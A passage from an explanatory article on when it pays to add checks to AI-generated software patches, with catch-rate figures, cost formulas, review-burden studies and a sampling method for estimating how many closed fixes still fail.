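A check that misses many of the same faults as the crash test might catch only 20% of wrong patches. The projects' existing tests caught at most 6 of the 33 wrong patches that stopped the crash, or 18%. For the best agent in *PatchBench*, variants of the crashing input exposed about 40% of the wrong patches that had stopped the original crash. The AI reviewer that judged 90 Django patches caught 30 of the 55 wrong ones, or 55%. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even different models together found only 56.7% of the planted errors. A catch rate of 70% is therefore optimistic for a single automatic check, though two checks that miss different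 patches could reach it together.

The calculation assumes that every correct patch stops the crash. This is nearly true, because among 734 results that Le and colleagues analysed, only one patch passed the maintainers' tests without stopping the crash. The calculation also assumes that the second check never rejects a correct patch, that the maintainers' tests are correct, and that the patch in question is typical of the 100.

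Suppose that an unnoticed failure would cost $5,000 and that a second check takes an engineer two hours at $100 an hour. If *q* is 32%, a check that catches 70% of failures costs $200 and prevents an average loss of about $1,130. A check that catches only 20% prevents about $320, so it is still worth doing if nothing better is available.

### When another check is not worth its price

A patch that has passed the stronger check has a 12.5% chance of being wrong. Suppose a third check, also costing $200, would catch 20% of the remaining failures. It would prevent an average loss of about $125, so it isn't worth doing unless an unnoticed failure would cost more than about $8,000. A third check that caught 70% of the remaining failures would prevent an average loss of about $440 and would be worth the money.

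For minor problems, even the second check may cost too much. If the patch fixes the layout of an internal report and an unnoticed failure would cost $300, the stronger check prevents an average loss of only $68. The team could run only the crash test, apply the patch and wait for complaints.

Choosing when to check can matter more than checking often. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent's work was checked at every step. The agent solved 76.0% of its tasks at 2.32 times the original total cost. With checks only as the agent was finishing, it solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the original cost. The difference in success is too small to mean much, but the additional checks clearly raised the cost without improving the results.

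False alarms add to the price of a check, because someone has to investigate each one. If a check rejects a share *a* of the working fixes and each false alarm costs *F*, the rule becomes

*q* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *q*) × *a* × *F*.

The AI reviewer of the Django patches cost about 12 cents a patch and wrongly rejected 2 of 35 correct ones. If an engineer needs an hour to clear up each false alarm, that adds almost $4 per patch, more than 30 times the reviewer's fee. The review is still well worth the money if each unnoticed failure costs $5,000. Adopting AI review can also add work for people across a whole project. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers read about 14% more comments per change after adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer, and also reviewed 10% more changes.

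A team that can't afford every worthwhile check should start with the ones that prevent the most loss per dollar. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) recommends the same measure for choosing between ways of securing software.

### Whether reviewing a fix costs as much as writing one

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that AI may be a poor use of resources for complex vulnerabilities. In a passage Wheeler quotes, they warn that reviewers will spend most of their time rejecting "an avalanche of unnecessary code". They also say judging whether a patch is fully correct often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one.

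Their attempts cost only $2.11 and $2.81 each, so generating the patch is a small part of the expense. If 26% of patches are clean fixes, a reviewer has to read an average of 3.8 to find one. Suppose each review costs $200 and, following the argument, writing a patch by hand also costs $200. The AI route then costs about $780 per clean fix, including only about $10 for the AI. Having one engineer write the patch and another review it costs $400.

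On these assumptions, the AI route becomes cheaper once more than 50% of the patches that reach the reviewer are right. For the easier bugs in Le and colleagues' tests, the crash test and an AI review that caught 55% of the wrong patches would bring that share to 82%. The reviewer would then need about 1.2 reviews per good fix, or roughly $250. So the argument is strong for hard vulnerabilities when a person reads every draft, but much weaker when cheap checks remove most of the bad patches first.

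The calculation leaves out factors on both sides. Rejecting a patch can be much quicker than approving one, because a single input that still triggers the fault is enough. But asking for more drafts doesn't always produce a good one, and nearly a third of the tasks in *PatchBench* were not solved by any agent. A patch written by hand may also be wrong. Anthropic's experience supports the view that checking is now the slow part. 1Password quotes Anthropic's May 2026 statement that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them.

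### How long people take to review AI-written changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures, drawn from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval and merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for the size of the change. They also drew about 9% more comments from people. The 20% is elapsed time, including waiting, so it doesn't show how many more hours reviewers worked. The AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

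The total workload grew much more than the time per change. The company had set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of changes with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the lost reviews had not been preventing many serious failures. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss other defects.

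*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found similar pressure among 2,590 developers at a large software company, who typically spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% had found it harder to keep up and 22% had found it easier. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty, though 68% of those asked said it had made their own reviews faster. Interviews suggest one reason is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help.

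Other sources differ on whether AI lengthens or shortens reviews, and by how much. In an undated LeadDev survey, 29% of respondents said reviews took longer with AI, 24% said it saved time and 47% saw no change. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that median time in review was 441.5% higher with high AI adoption than with low. Faros sells software for tracking engineering work, and its figure covers whole workflows, so it may reflect larger changes and longer queues as well as harder reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-written changes on public GitHub projects merged several times faster than human-written ones.

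A fast merge can mean nobody looked closely. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review of any kind for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers of open-source AI projects now write about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024.

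None of these studies measured how long it takes to confirm that an AI-written fix is right, which is needed to estimate *k*. A team can record this time in its own reviews. It should also treat approvals given without a real look as having a *c* close to zero, however quick they are.

Reviewing a fix takes less effort when the person submitting it has done some of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that reviewers' willingness to spend time on an AI-written change depended on things like a clear scope, reasons specific to the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer for the change later. Someone who submits an AI's fix can at least supply the failing case and the results before and after the fix.

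### The cost of delay

The argument against more checking is that the fault remains while people check a fix that might repair it. Delays can already be long. *PatchBench* cites a Google Project Zero figure that software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix vulnerabilities in 2021.

Suppose that leaving the fault in the earlier example unfixed costs an expected $400 a day, and that the stronger check would delay the patch by three days. The delay adds to the loss only if the patch works, so its expected cost is 68% of $1,200, or about $810. Adding the $200 for the check brings the total to about $1,010, just under the $1,130 that the check saves. If the check took four days, it would cost more than it saved.

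When checking a fix would delay it, a team can often apply the fix first and check it afterwards. This still exposes a failure, provided that someone can undo the fix and that it can't do serious damage in the meantime. The need for a quick fix is therefore a poor reason to close the ticket before checking. Delay is a stronger argument against checking when the fix could itself cause harm, such as a change to a payment system or a medical device, because the team then has to either leave the fault in place while it checks or risk applying an unchecked fix.

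### Measuring your own false assurance rate

A team can estimate how often its own closed problems remain unsolved by rechecking a random sample of them. It should first decide which problems count, such as those closed between 30 and 120 days ago after an AI-suggested fix. It should then draw the sample with a random number generator, because people tend to pick cases that are easy to recheck. The recheck has to be stronger than the check that closed the problem, and someone who didn't make the fix should do it. For example, if developers closed tickets after rerunning the failing case, the recheck could add variants and normal use.

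Suppose that 6 of 60 fixes turn out to have failed. The estimated rate is 10%, but another sample of 60 could easily have contained 3 failures or 10. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval,

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *p* is the share of failures in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96. Over many samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 6 failures in 60, the interval runs from 4.7% to 20.1%. If the team closed 1,200 problems in that period, somewhere between about 55 and 240 of them are probably still unsolved.

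A sample of 60 fixes is too small for most comparisons. If 3 of 60 human fixes had failed, the interval for their failure rate would run from 1.7% to 13.7%. That overlaps so much with the interval for the AI's fixes that the team couldn't conclude the AI's fixes were worse. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval. For example, 24 failures in 240 fixes would give an interval of 6.8% to 14.4%.

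The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. If the recheck finds just 80% of failed fixes, the best estimate rises from 10% to 12.5%. If it sometimes rejects fixes that work, the estimate will be too high, so someone should examine each apparent failure. The team should also report how many of the sampled cases it couldn't recheck, since problems that are hard to test may be the most likely to remain. If the AI model or the team's checks change, the team needs a new sample. Minitab's *What is acceptance sampling?* similarly recommends sampling factory deliveries, particularly when the quality of a supplier's process is unknown.

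The team can use the measured false assurance rate as *q* in the decision rule for a problem that has passed all its current checks. With a $5,000 loss and a new $200 check that catches 70% of the remaining failures, the check is worth adding if *q* is above 5.7%. The interval from the sample of 60 includes values above and below 5.7%, so the team can't yet be confident about whether to add the check. With 24 failures in 240, the whole interval lies above 5.7%, so the team should add it.
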